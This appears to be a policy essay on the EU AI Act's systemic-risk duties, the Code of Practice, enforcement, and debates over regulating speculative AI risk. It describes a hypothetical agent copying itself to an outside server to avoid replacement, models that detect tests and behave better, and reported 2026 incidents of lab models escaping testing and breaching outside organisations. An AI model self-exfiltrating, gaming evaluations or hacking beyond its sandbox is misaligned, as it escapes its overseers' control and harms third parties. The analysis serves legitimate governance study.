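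Qureshi and colleagues believe that even the smallest ESM3 passes the computation part of this test, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That figure is almost certainly for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, training the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, on the 771 billion tokens they report takes about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a tenth of what the guidelines require. The small version, which is the one anybody can download, seems to fail both parts of the test, and this would make the gap wider than they think.

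Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, so the legislators had apparently thought about models that process them. But the Commission can designate a model only if it is already general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues would like the Commission to interpret "generality" broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines, which are not binding. They also consider export controls, new biotechnology laws, and an amendment that would let the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. The amendment would solve the problem most directly but need a long legislative process.

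### From Article 55 to the Code

The Future of Life Institute's edition of *Article 55* sets out four duties for developers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" that may come from developing, selling or using it.
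- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Article 55 does not list the risks or set a standard for acceptable risk. The Code sets out much of the procedure, which every signatory must apply to four specified risks: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

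Suppose a company plans to release a model that will maintain other firms' software as an agent. The company first writes a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risk, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It then has to follow these steps for the risk of loss of control.

When the company identifies systemic risks, it must include loss of control, which is one of the four specified risks. It must also work out whether other dangers, such as major accidents, loss of privacy or concentration of power, are systemic. It then writes scenarios, such as one in which the agent finds out that the company is going to replace it and copies itself to an outside server. The company can use philosophical argument here, because a scenario need not describe something that has happened before.

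To **analyse** the risk, the company reviews research, forecasts and records of past incidents. It also tests the model, perhaps by putting the agent in a simulated office network with an email about its replacement. The testers need to consider whether the model has detected the test, because it may then behave better than usual. Finally, the company estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The Code allows these estimates to be numbers or words such as "unlikely" and "high".

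The company must decide whether the model's risk is acceptable. It must already have defined measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For example, it might distinguish agents that cannot copy themselves, agents that can if testers supply the passwords, and agents that can get the passwords unaided. It must explain why the risk is acceptable at the model's tier, and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it is.

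To mitigate the risk, the company could restrict the agent's permissions, monitor its actions, train it further or offer it only to vetted customers. It then repeats the analysis. It also has to secure the model against theft, including by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

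**Report.** By the time the model goes on sale, the AI Office must normally have a report that justifies the release and describes what would invalidate the justification. The company updates the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable, with some exceptions. After a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline after the company learns of its involvement |
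|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

If the agent actually copied itself to an outside server, the company would have five days to report it. A near miss has no separate deadline, but it can require the company to revise its report on the model.

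The procedure makes developers test speculative claims where they can, which partly answers the objection to regulating such risks. Its weakest step is deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because the company defines the tiers, chooses the safety margin and assesses its own result. The tiers also don't solve the problem of unknown probabilities, since a company can measure how often an agent copies itself in a test but still has to guess what this implies about the chance of a disaster. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless expects the Code to improve AI safety meaningfully if enough developers adopt it.

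### Signatories, powers and fines

The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies have models with systemic risk, because the Commission's *General FAQ* allows companies without such models to sign the safety chapter too. Meta declined to sign, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

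Companies that refuse to sign the Code of Practice must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission in some other way that they comply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation goes too far, since Meta did not sign, but these benefits do put some pressure on companies to sign.

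The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). That grace period has ended, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and request changes. Member states share enforcement of the wider Act, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls a hybrid model. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can also complain to the Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened two days before the new powers began.

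The Commission needs stronger evidence to demand safeguards than a developer needs to start assessing a risk. Article 55 requires developers to assess "possible" systemic risks. But under Article 93, the Commission may request measures to mitigate a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A thought experiment alone would hardly meet that standard. The Commission may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation for such a request. Before the Commission requests any of these measures, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers binding.

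A developer that ignores one of these requests risks a fine. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. It must take commitments under the Code into account in setting the amount, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

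The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, left this system largely unchanged. The Commission's edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none of them are in the articles on classification, notification, requests for measures or fines. According to the Council of the EU's copy of the proposal, the duties for general-purpose models already applied when the Omnibus was proposed, but most of the rules for high-risk AI systems did not. The Omnibus postponed those high-risk rules.

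## Does product-safety law suit risks of this kind?

Some people who accept that AI could do large-scale harm still think product-safety law is the wrong way to prevent it. Such a law assumes that a product has a purpose, that its manufacturer can work out what might go wrong in use, and that the danger to the public begins when the product goes on sale. General-purpose models don't fit these assumptions well, because much of what could go wrong depends on what other companies and criminals do with them. They can also be dangerous before they go on sale. In the summer of 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers while the companies were still testing them.

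This mismatch could be a reason to remove systemic risk from the AI Act or to regulate it through a different kind of law.

### Bryson's defence of a boring law

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, advised on the AI Act from its earliest stages. Her chapter *From Definition to Regulation*, in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025), edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, calls the Act "a rock-solid piece of legislation" and praises it as "beautifully boring" because it simply applies product law to software.

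Software companies used to object that their programs were services, built on other people's code that kept changing. Bryson compares this to a builder blaming a collapsed bridge on bad concrete. A company should check the code it buys in, use fixed versions of it, and make sure that a program that keeps learning after it is sold still performs as promised. She thinks well-run firms do most of this anyway. An American think tank had estimated that complying with the original proposal would cost each company about €2 million a year. Her co-author Meeri Haataja, who has run software companies, calculated the cost at roughly €80,000 to €200,000.

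Bryson also wants the law to regulate programs by their effects on people, regardless of how they work. Someone denied a loan deserves an explanation, she says, even if the bank decides with "clockwork and hamsters". This principle is hard to reconcile with a special legal category for very advanced models.

She thinks worries about generative AI and artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly any intellectual task a person can) "got shoehorned into the Act in the mayhem of 2023". She rejects the claim that nobody foresaw ChatGPT, because she had been thinking about such systems all along, as presumably had anyone who had seen *Star Trek*. She suspects that the big developers wanted rules expensive enough to keep smaller rivals out. She is right that negotiators added the systemic-risk tier in 2023. Her suspicion about the companies is harder to believe, because Google argued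 against a binding top tier.

Bryson's deeper objection is about responsibility: calling a thing artificial means that somebody made it on purpose and must answer for it. The third draft of the Code of Practice, from March 2025, cited Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as laying down the precautionary principle. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, Bryson replied that the article concerns environmental standards and mentions the principle only in passing. She argues that people did not design the ecosystem, whereas artefacts are "entirely subject to design", and those who build, buy and deploy them are responsible for them. She says developers should not build or release products that nobody can use responsibly.

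She is only partly right about the law. Article 191 does concern the environment, but the EU's courts have applied the precautionary principle to public health since the early 2000s, and the general rules on consumer goods require authorities to take it into account. The EU therefore already applies precaution to artefacts.

Bryson's point about design also goes too far. Developers choose a model's data, structure and training method, as she insists, but they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do. A chemist who has planned every step of making a new compound may still not know whether it is poisonous. Bryson can correctly reply that the chemist is responsible either way, but assigning responsibility for a danger doesn't establish how large it is. Her own rule against building products that nobody can use responsibly is stricter than anything in the Code. It also requires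 precaution, because a developer could follow it only by judging some dangers before they appeared.

Bryson would still keep the systemic-risk rules. When Parliament considered limiting the whole Act to the few biggest companies, she thought the idea "terrifyingly wrong", because small firms such as Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, can do a lot of harm. She says the limit survived for generative AI, where she considers it appropriate. She thinks the big companies deserve the extra costs because they forced the subject on legislators. The Act sets no limit by company size, but few small companies could afford the computation that brings a model under the rules.

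In her comments on the Code, she takes nearly the opposite view of size. She objects to adjusting duties to the size of the developer because the scale of the harm is what matters, and she holds that nobody should take on a project without the resources to cover its liabilities. She argues that every organisation that makes AI products has a slight chance of creating systemic risk, so all of them should monitor for it and outsiders should monitor them. The two positions are compatible if every developer has to watch for large-scale harm and only the largest have to complete the full procedure. She also thought the procedure was badly overwritten, as the draft's safety section ran to 61 pages, compared with four for copyright.

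With these concessions, Bryson is much closer to the Act's defenders than her remark about shoehorning suggests. She accepts that developers should look for systemic risk before it does harm. She mainly objects to treating AI as an exception to ordinary engineering and to letting people preoccupied with AGI write the instructions.

### Is the category fit for use?

Carey objects to the concept of systemic risk itself. He argues that the legislators could not say what the risks were and so wrote their uncertainty permanently into the law, which he calls institutionalised uncertainty. The standard for high-impact capabilities keeps changing. The computation threshold is exact, and by Carey's figures about 25 models exceeded it in 2025, but it does not identify the harms the law is meant to prevent.

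Carey illustrates the difficulty with EU rules on fishing nets, which he uses to show how the law can adopt a scientific belief that turns out to be wrong. The EU regulated mesh size so that small fish could escape, and scientists later questioned whether catching the large fish and sparing the small ones was good for the stock. But the net rule was precise, and a vaguer duty to keep the stock healthy would have survived the change of opinion. While the science is unsettled, legislators have to choose between a clear rule that may be mistaken and an open one that companies find hard to predict. Courts have long applied open standards such as negligence, which become clearer as judges decide cases. No court has yet decided a case on systemic risk from AI, so Carey's description of the rules is accurate for 2026 but may not be for 2036.

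Carey's complaint about delegation is stronger. Companies that create the risks also assess them, and they helped to write the Code. Carey expects them to prefer risks they can quantify, and he cites the demotion of fundamental rights in the drafts. Since he wrote, the final Code has limited this freedom by fixing four risks that no signatory may leave out. Ease of measurement can't fully explain that list, because the drafters kept loss of control and dropped discrimination, which is easier to test for. Researchers can test a hiring model for discrimination by changing the names on otherwise identical applications, but nobody has an equally simple test for loss of control. Carey's point still applies to the level of acceptable risk, which each company proposes for itself.

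Carey also identifies a gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems. A firm that builds a product on another company's advanced model has few duties beyond transparency, unless the product counts as high-risk. Suppose an accountancy firm gives an agent the passwords to its clients' bank accounts. The model's developer may not have known about the passwords, and the accountants don't have to assess systemic risk. Drafting the Code better would not solve this, because the Code is written for model developers.

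Martin Ebers, the legal scholar who accused the Code's drafters of overreach, argues that the Act departs from its own risk-based approach when it regulates models. A risk-based law sets stricter duties for riskier uses. One model may write birthday poems in one product and help decide asylum applications in another, so the amount of computation used to train it doesn't show how risky each use is. Carey agrees, and adds that the rules replace a graduated scale with a yes-or-no classification. Ebers still supports risk-based regulation and believes officials can apply the Act in a risk-based way.

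Toxicologists distinguish a hazard, which is a substance's capacity to do harm, from a risk, which also depends on who comes into contact with it. The AI Act selects models roughly by hazard and then requires their developers to assess the risk. This is reasonable when a model brings the same danger to many products and the firms that build those products can't remove it, as with the ability to find software flaws. It makes less sense for unfair asylum decisions, which depend heavily on how the immigration office uses the model's output. Ebers's criticism is therefore weaker for cyberattacks and weapons than for many risks to fundamental rights.

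It also assumes that the rest of the Act follows a consistent method. Tobias Mahler, a law professor in Oslo who also contributed to Raue and colleagues, considers the Act a patchwork of strategies that use risk in different and sometimes inconsistent ways. Bryson would have preferred a sliding scale, on which a company's efforts depend on its own assessment of the risk, but she reports that software firms seem to prefer fixed categories because they want certainty.

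Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue that the law needs the concept of systemic risk but that the AI Act ties it too closely to the most advanced models. One of Bryson's examples supports them. She says that the highest-risk AI so far was the kind that tracked people "liking kittens" online, and that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica made it dangerous only years later. Researchers dispute whether Cambridge Analytica changed many votes, but the example shows that unsophisticated software can reach enough people to worry a government.

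If legislators dropped the condition about capability, almost any popular program might qualify, and the AI Office would have to supervise far more firms. A more modest change would let a model's reach count by itself. The Act already comes close to this, since the Commission can designate a model partly because of its impact. But the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. Changing that phrase would answer much of Hacker and colleagues' criticism without covering every chatbot.

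### Drugs, aircraft and chemicals

Defenders of the Act can answer the objection from legal form by pointing to medicines, which companies must test before anyone knows all their uses. Doctors can prescribe a medicine for illnesses that the company never studied. Before selling a new medicine in the EU, a company must test it for toxicity, often including effects on pregnancy, as well as for its effect on the illness it is meant to treat. Governments tightened these requirements after thalidomide, a sedative of the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

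Aircraft manufacturers must show that any catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, even though they don't know every route airlines will fly. Engineers usually take "extremely improbable" to mean less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight.

Chemicals regulation is the closest comparison. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, companies must register most substances they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year, and supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage doesn't measure how poisonous a substance is, but regulators use it because they can check it easily and because people are more likely to meet a chemical made in bulk. The AI Act's computation threshold is a similarly crude shortcut. REACH even partly remedies Carey's blind spot, because a firm that uses a dangerous substance in a way its supplier has not covered may have to assess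 that use itself.

These examples show that product law can require checks for hazards without a complete list of uses, but not that the checks will work for AI. Toxicologists know which organs to examine, and aircraft engineers can estimate the chance that two pumps will fail on the same flight. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for an AI agent. Medicine regulators can also weigh a drug's side effects against its measured benefit for a particular group of patients, whereas the benefits of a general-purpose model are as varied as its uses.

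Aviation also shows the danger of self-assessment. US regulators had let Boeing's own staff handle much of the approval of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed. Bryson cites Boeing when she argues that AI developers need external audits.

The AI Act is unusual among these laws in how little it regulates the period before sale.

| Product | Rules while it is still under development |
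|---|---|
| Medicine | The company needs authorisation before it tests the medicine on people |
| Aircraft | A prototype needs permission to fly |
| Chemical | Research is largely exempt from registration, but for larger quantities the company must notify the EU's chemicals agency, which can impose conditions |
| General-purpose AI model | The Act exempts research, testing and development before the model is on the market |

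### The escapes of 2026

The first dispute over enforcement now centres on the exemption in the last row. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations.

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supply is free. It can do this by opening the model to the public in a chatbot, selling other firms access to it, or offering it as a download. Putting an AI system into service means supplying it for its first use for its intended purpose, whether by the developer or by someone else.

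Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said in Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI's incident affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a lab.

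The official's reading has little support in the Act's text. A developer's duties depend on whether somebody has supplied the model, and a model that escapes has not been supplied. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo, its owner has not placed it on the market. An effect on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but it doesn't determine when the developer's duties begin. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for a law about escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act already covers them.

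The research exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition does not describe an accidental attack on another company very well.

The Commission might do better to ask what the companies were using their unreleased models for. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. For example, staff might use an unreleased model for months to write code. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), Andrš argues that the AI Act may cover such models. She notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach was a research model that the company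 used only internally.

The Act's explanatory text is unclear about whether internal use of an unreleased model is covered. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* repeats the definition that excludes research models and prototypes before release, and states that duties apply once a model is on the market. But it exempts internal use only if the work is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, and it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A lawyer could infer that the duties cover some internal use. Even then, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI was using its research model for work, not just testing it, because Article 2 exempts testing.

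Another argument relies on the models that both companies already sell in the EU. The Article 55 duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development. The legal publisher Lexis+ cites a question-and-answer paper in which the Commission recognises that some duties relate to the development stage. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

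This is probably the Commission's best argument, since the Commission would not have to treat an escaped model as if it were on sale. But it would still need to connect the failure to a model that the Act covers. The argument would not work against a company that had never released a model, however dangerous its experiments were. Scannell is probably right about a model that a company only tests.

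The Commission began using its enforcement powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Virkkunen said the requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

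On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The experts were concerned that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. The same day Virkkunen said that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with her official's statement that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, which is when these agents escaped.

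By 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings. A spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, while Stanciuc relayed Bloomberg's report that proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. If it opens proceedings, it must follow a regulation that took effect in August, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation lets companies see the file and reply in writing to preliminary findings before any fine, so the main legal question may remain open for some time.

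Of the four risks in the Code, product law fits loss of control worst. A developer can lose control of a model that it never intended to sell, whereas most criminals can misuse a model only after its developer releases it, unless they steal it first.

### Other kinds of law

Liability is the alternative closest to Bryson's view. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, which delighted her. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was negligent. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This is a sensible remedy for a patient harmed by a faulty medical program.

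The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it, and a manufacturer has a defence if it did not place the product on the market. Other laws may cover such a case. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the breach under California's computer-crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. But no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of damages is weakest as a deterrent against the largest harms. A developer may also be long bankrupt by the time people figure out how to misuse its code, as Bryson notes in her comments on the Code. Compulsory insurance would help with both problems, but only up to the amount that insurers were willing to cover.

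**Licensing** would require a developer to get permission before it trained, used or released a highly capable model. A licence for training or internal use would apply before a model escaped, and a public authority would decide how much risk was acceptable. The authority would need a way to tell whether a model was safe enough, and nobody has one. It would also need many experts. Before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Slow or expensive licensing would also protect companies that already had licences, so Bryson's worry about big firms shutting out small ones would be more serious than it is under the present Act.

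A third possibility is **bank-style supervision**. Bank supervisors examine the institution as a whole, question its managers throughout the year and can make it hold more capital. They also run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a hypothetical recession. Financial crises are better documented than AI catastrophes, as Carey says, but regulators also require banks to prepare for events that have never happened.

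An AI supervisor could inspect a developer's test environment and order improvements whether or not a model was on sale. It could also look for a flaw shared by the models of many lenders, which would address the financial kind of systemic risk. Bryson admires a similar approach in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of the largest online platforms, because officials can negotiate with companies and adjust penalties as the companies respond. The AI Act allows some of this through its provisions for talks and binding commitments. But supervisors who work closely with companies may come to share their outlook. Also, a bank supervisor that is unsure can require a bank to hold more capital, and AI has no equivalent of capital.

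A separate statute could start developers' duties at any point legislators considered dangerous, such as the beginning of a large training run or the first time a model can reach the internet. The EU already has a directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, which regulates work in closed laboratories whether or not anyone plans to sell the result. A similar law for AI would deal with the escapes directly and leave the AI Act as the ordinary product law that Bryson wanted. But it would take years to negotiate, and companies would dispute where one law ended and the other began.

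Amending the research exemption would be quicker. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, even though it changed much more than one clause. Legislators could keep the exemption for closed experiments and withdraw it when a developer tests a highly capable model without reliably isolating it from outside computers. Developers would object that a realistic test of an agent often needs an outside connection. Drug companies likewise need to test on human volunteers, and the law allows this only with prior permission.

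## What is the case for keeping speculative risk out of legislation?

Some people would oppose duties on systemic risk in any kind of law, because they think legislators should not impose obligations to prevent a harm that nobody has demonstrated. They would still let debate about AI risk guide what research governments fund and what dangers they watch for, but they would not support binding rules until there is evidence.

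The position is easier to defend if near misses and alarming test results count as evidence along with injuries, so that legislators need only point to something that has happened. A premature law does harm from its first day. Companies pay for tests that may turn out to measure the wrong thing, some useful products never appear, and the officials and consultants who run the procedure gain a stake in keeping it. Mistakes in a debate do much less harm. AI also changes so quickly that a legislator who waits two years will know much more about it.

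Sceptics offer several arguments for waiting, and some are much better than others.

### Unreliable probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They don't object to such forecasting as an academic exercise. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a reason, and that a number with no method behind it doesn't provide one.

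An insurance company can justify a driver's premium by pointing to the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no comparable record. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither comparison helps much in predicting whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid big enough to threaten humanity hits Earth, even though nobody has observed such an impact, because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who forecast extinction by AI are guessing, because they have neither records nor a theory to work from.

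They consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best attempt so far to collect such guesses. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events a year or two ahead. The others were experts on AI and other dangers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would forecast. This method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that if you expect the others to think carefully, your best strategy is to think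 carefully too.

| Event caused by AI | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also disagreed among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of them put the chance at 12 per cent or more and another quarter at 0.25 per cent or less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

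The comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* give further reasons for caution. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has worried about AI for years, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out of the tournament. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates around a million times lower when asked for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but even a much smaller effect could matter when the answers are fractions of 1 per cent.

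Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no one can tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. They forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second forecaster's minimum changes his forecasts only for the 1 per cent of events with true probabilities below it. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, he loses roughly 0.01 points on each of those events. Averaged over all events, his disadvantage is about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 points.

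Luck makes the scores vary far more than that. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average score over N events has a random error of about √(0.1/N). To get this error well below 0.0001, each forecaster needs on the order of 100 million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each forecaster would need about a trillion.

These figures are less damning than they look, because most of the luck comes from giving the two forecasters different events. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the improbable ones, and the better forecaster has a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score under the logarithmic rule after about 100,000 questions. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, roughly 1,000 are enough. Such a test would be laborious but possible. It still wouldn't show whether someone good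 at judging the risk of rare floods is also good at judging the risk from machines that don't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the lack of comparable cases is the real difficulty.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent probability to the progress AI then made on four benchmarks, and the experts had given it 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and the experts 8.6 per cent.

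Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern over the following period. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was nearly exact, at 40 per cent against an actual 40.7, though the median for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 percentage points too low.

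The forecasts of extinction could be badly wrong in either direction. A follow-up survey gives some reason to think they were too low. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the superforecasters raised their median estimate for 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, so someone who now expects it sooner should also expect more danger. But the institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about long-run risk, and the speed at which AI learns mathematics is weak evidence of whether it will kill anyone. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction, at 0.088 per cent among the superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the experts.

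How a legislator should respond depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on anyone who wants to restrict freedom, so they deliberately leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. Yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that a policy would raise it.

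The philosopher Huw Price (2024) reverses the burden of proof in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people may ignore it. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that seals in its booster rockets could fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed to keep catastrophic failures to no more than one in 100,000 launches. Engineers at the agency, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on, put the real figure at about one in 100.

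Price is mainly concerned with when to take a risk seriously, which is a lower bar than when to pass a law. He notes that criminal courts, unlike hospitals, would rather miss a real case than act on a false one, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Legislation resembles both, since it protects some people and constrains others. A duty to test a model is a fairly light constraint on a company compared with a ban on training one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a strong argument against banning AI development because somebody puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. Their argument is much weaker against the AI Act, which doesn't rely on any such figure.

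Despite their low estimates of the risk from AI, the superforecasters gave it the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI, and recommends that policymakers describe uncertainty in ways that don't require a probability.

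### Claims that nothing could refute

Some sceptics say it isn't scientific to claim that AI will one day escape human control, because no observation could count against the claim. Believers take a model's misbehaviour in a test as a warning, but if the model behaves well, they can say that it detected the test or that the dangerous models haven't arrived yet. A legislature that accepted this reasoning could never find out that its law was unnecessary.

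The tournament gives this complaint some support. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. The most and least worried participants also made largely similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, so events may not settle the argument soon.

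Some people who worry about AI risk have nevertheless made predictions that could be proved wrong. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes how AI might develop from month to month until it surpasses and perhaps destroys humanity. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, graded its claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, and revised that estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026.

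Kokotajlo had made an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that its technical predictions held up but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. For example, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the AI Act's threshold. But whether AI escapes control depends on how companies, governments and ordinary users behave as well as on what AI can do, and the forecast was poor at predicting their behaviour.

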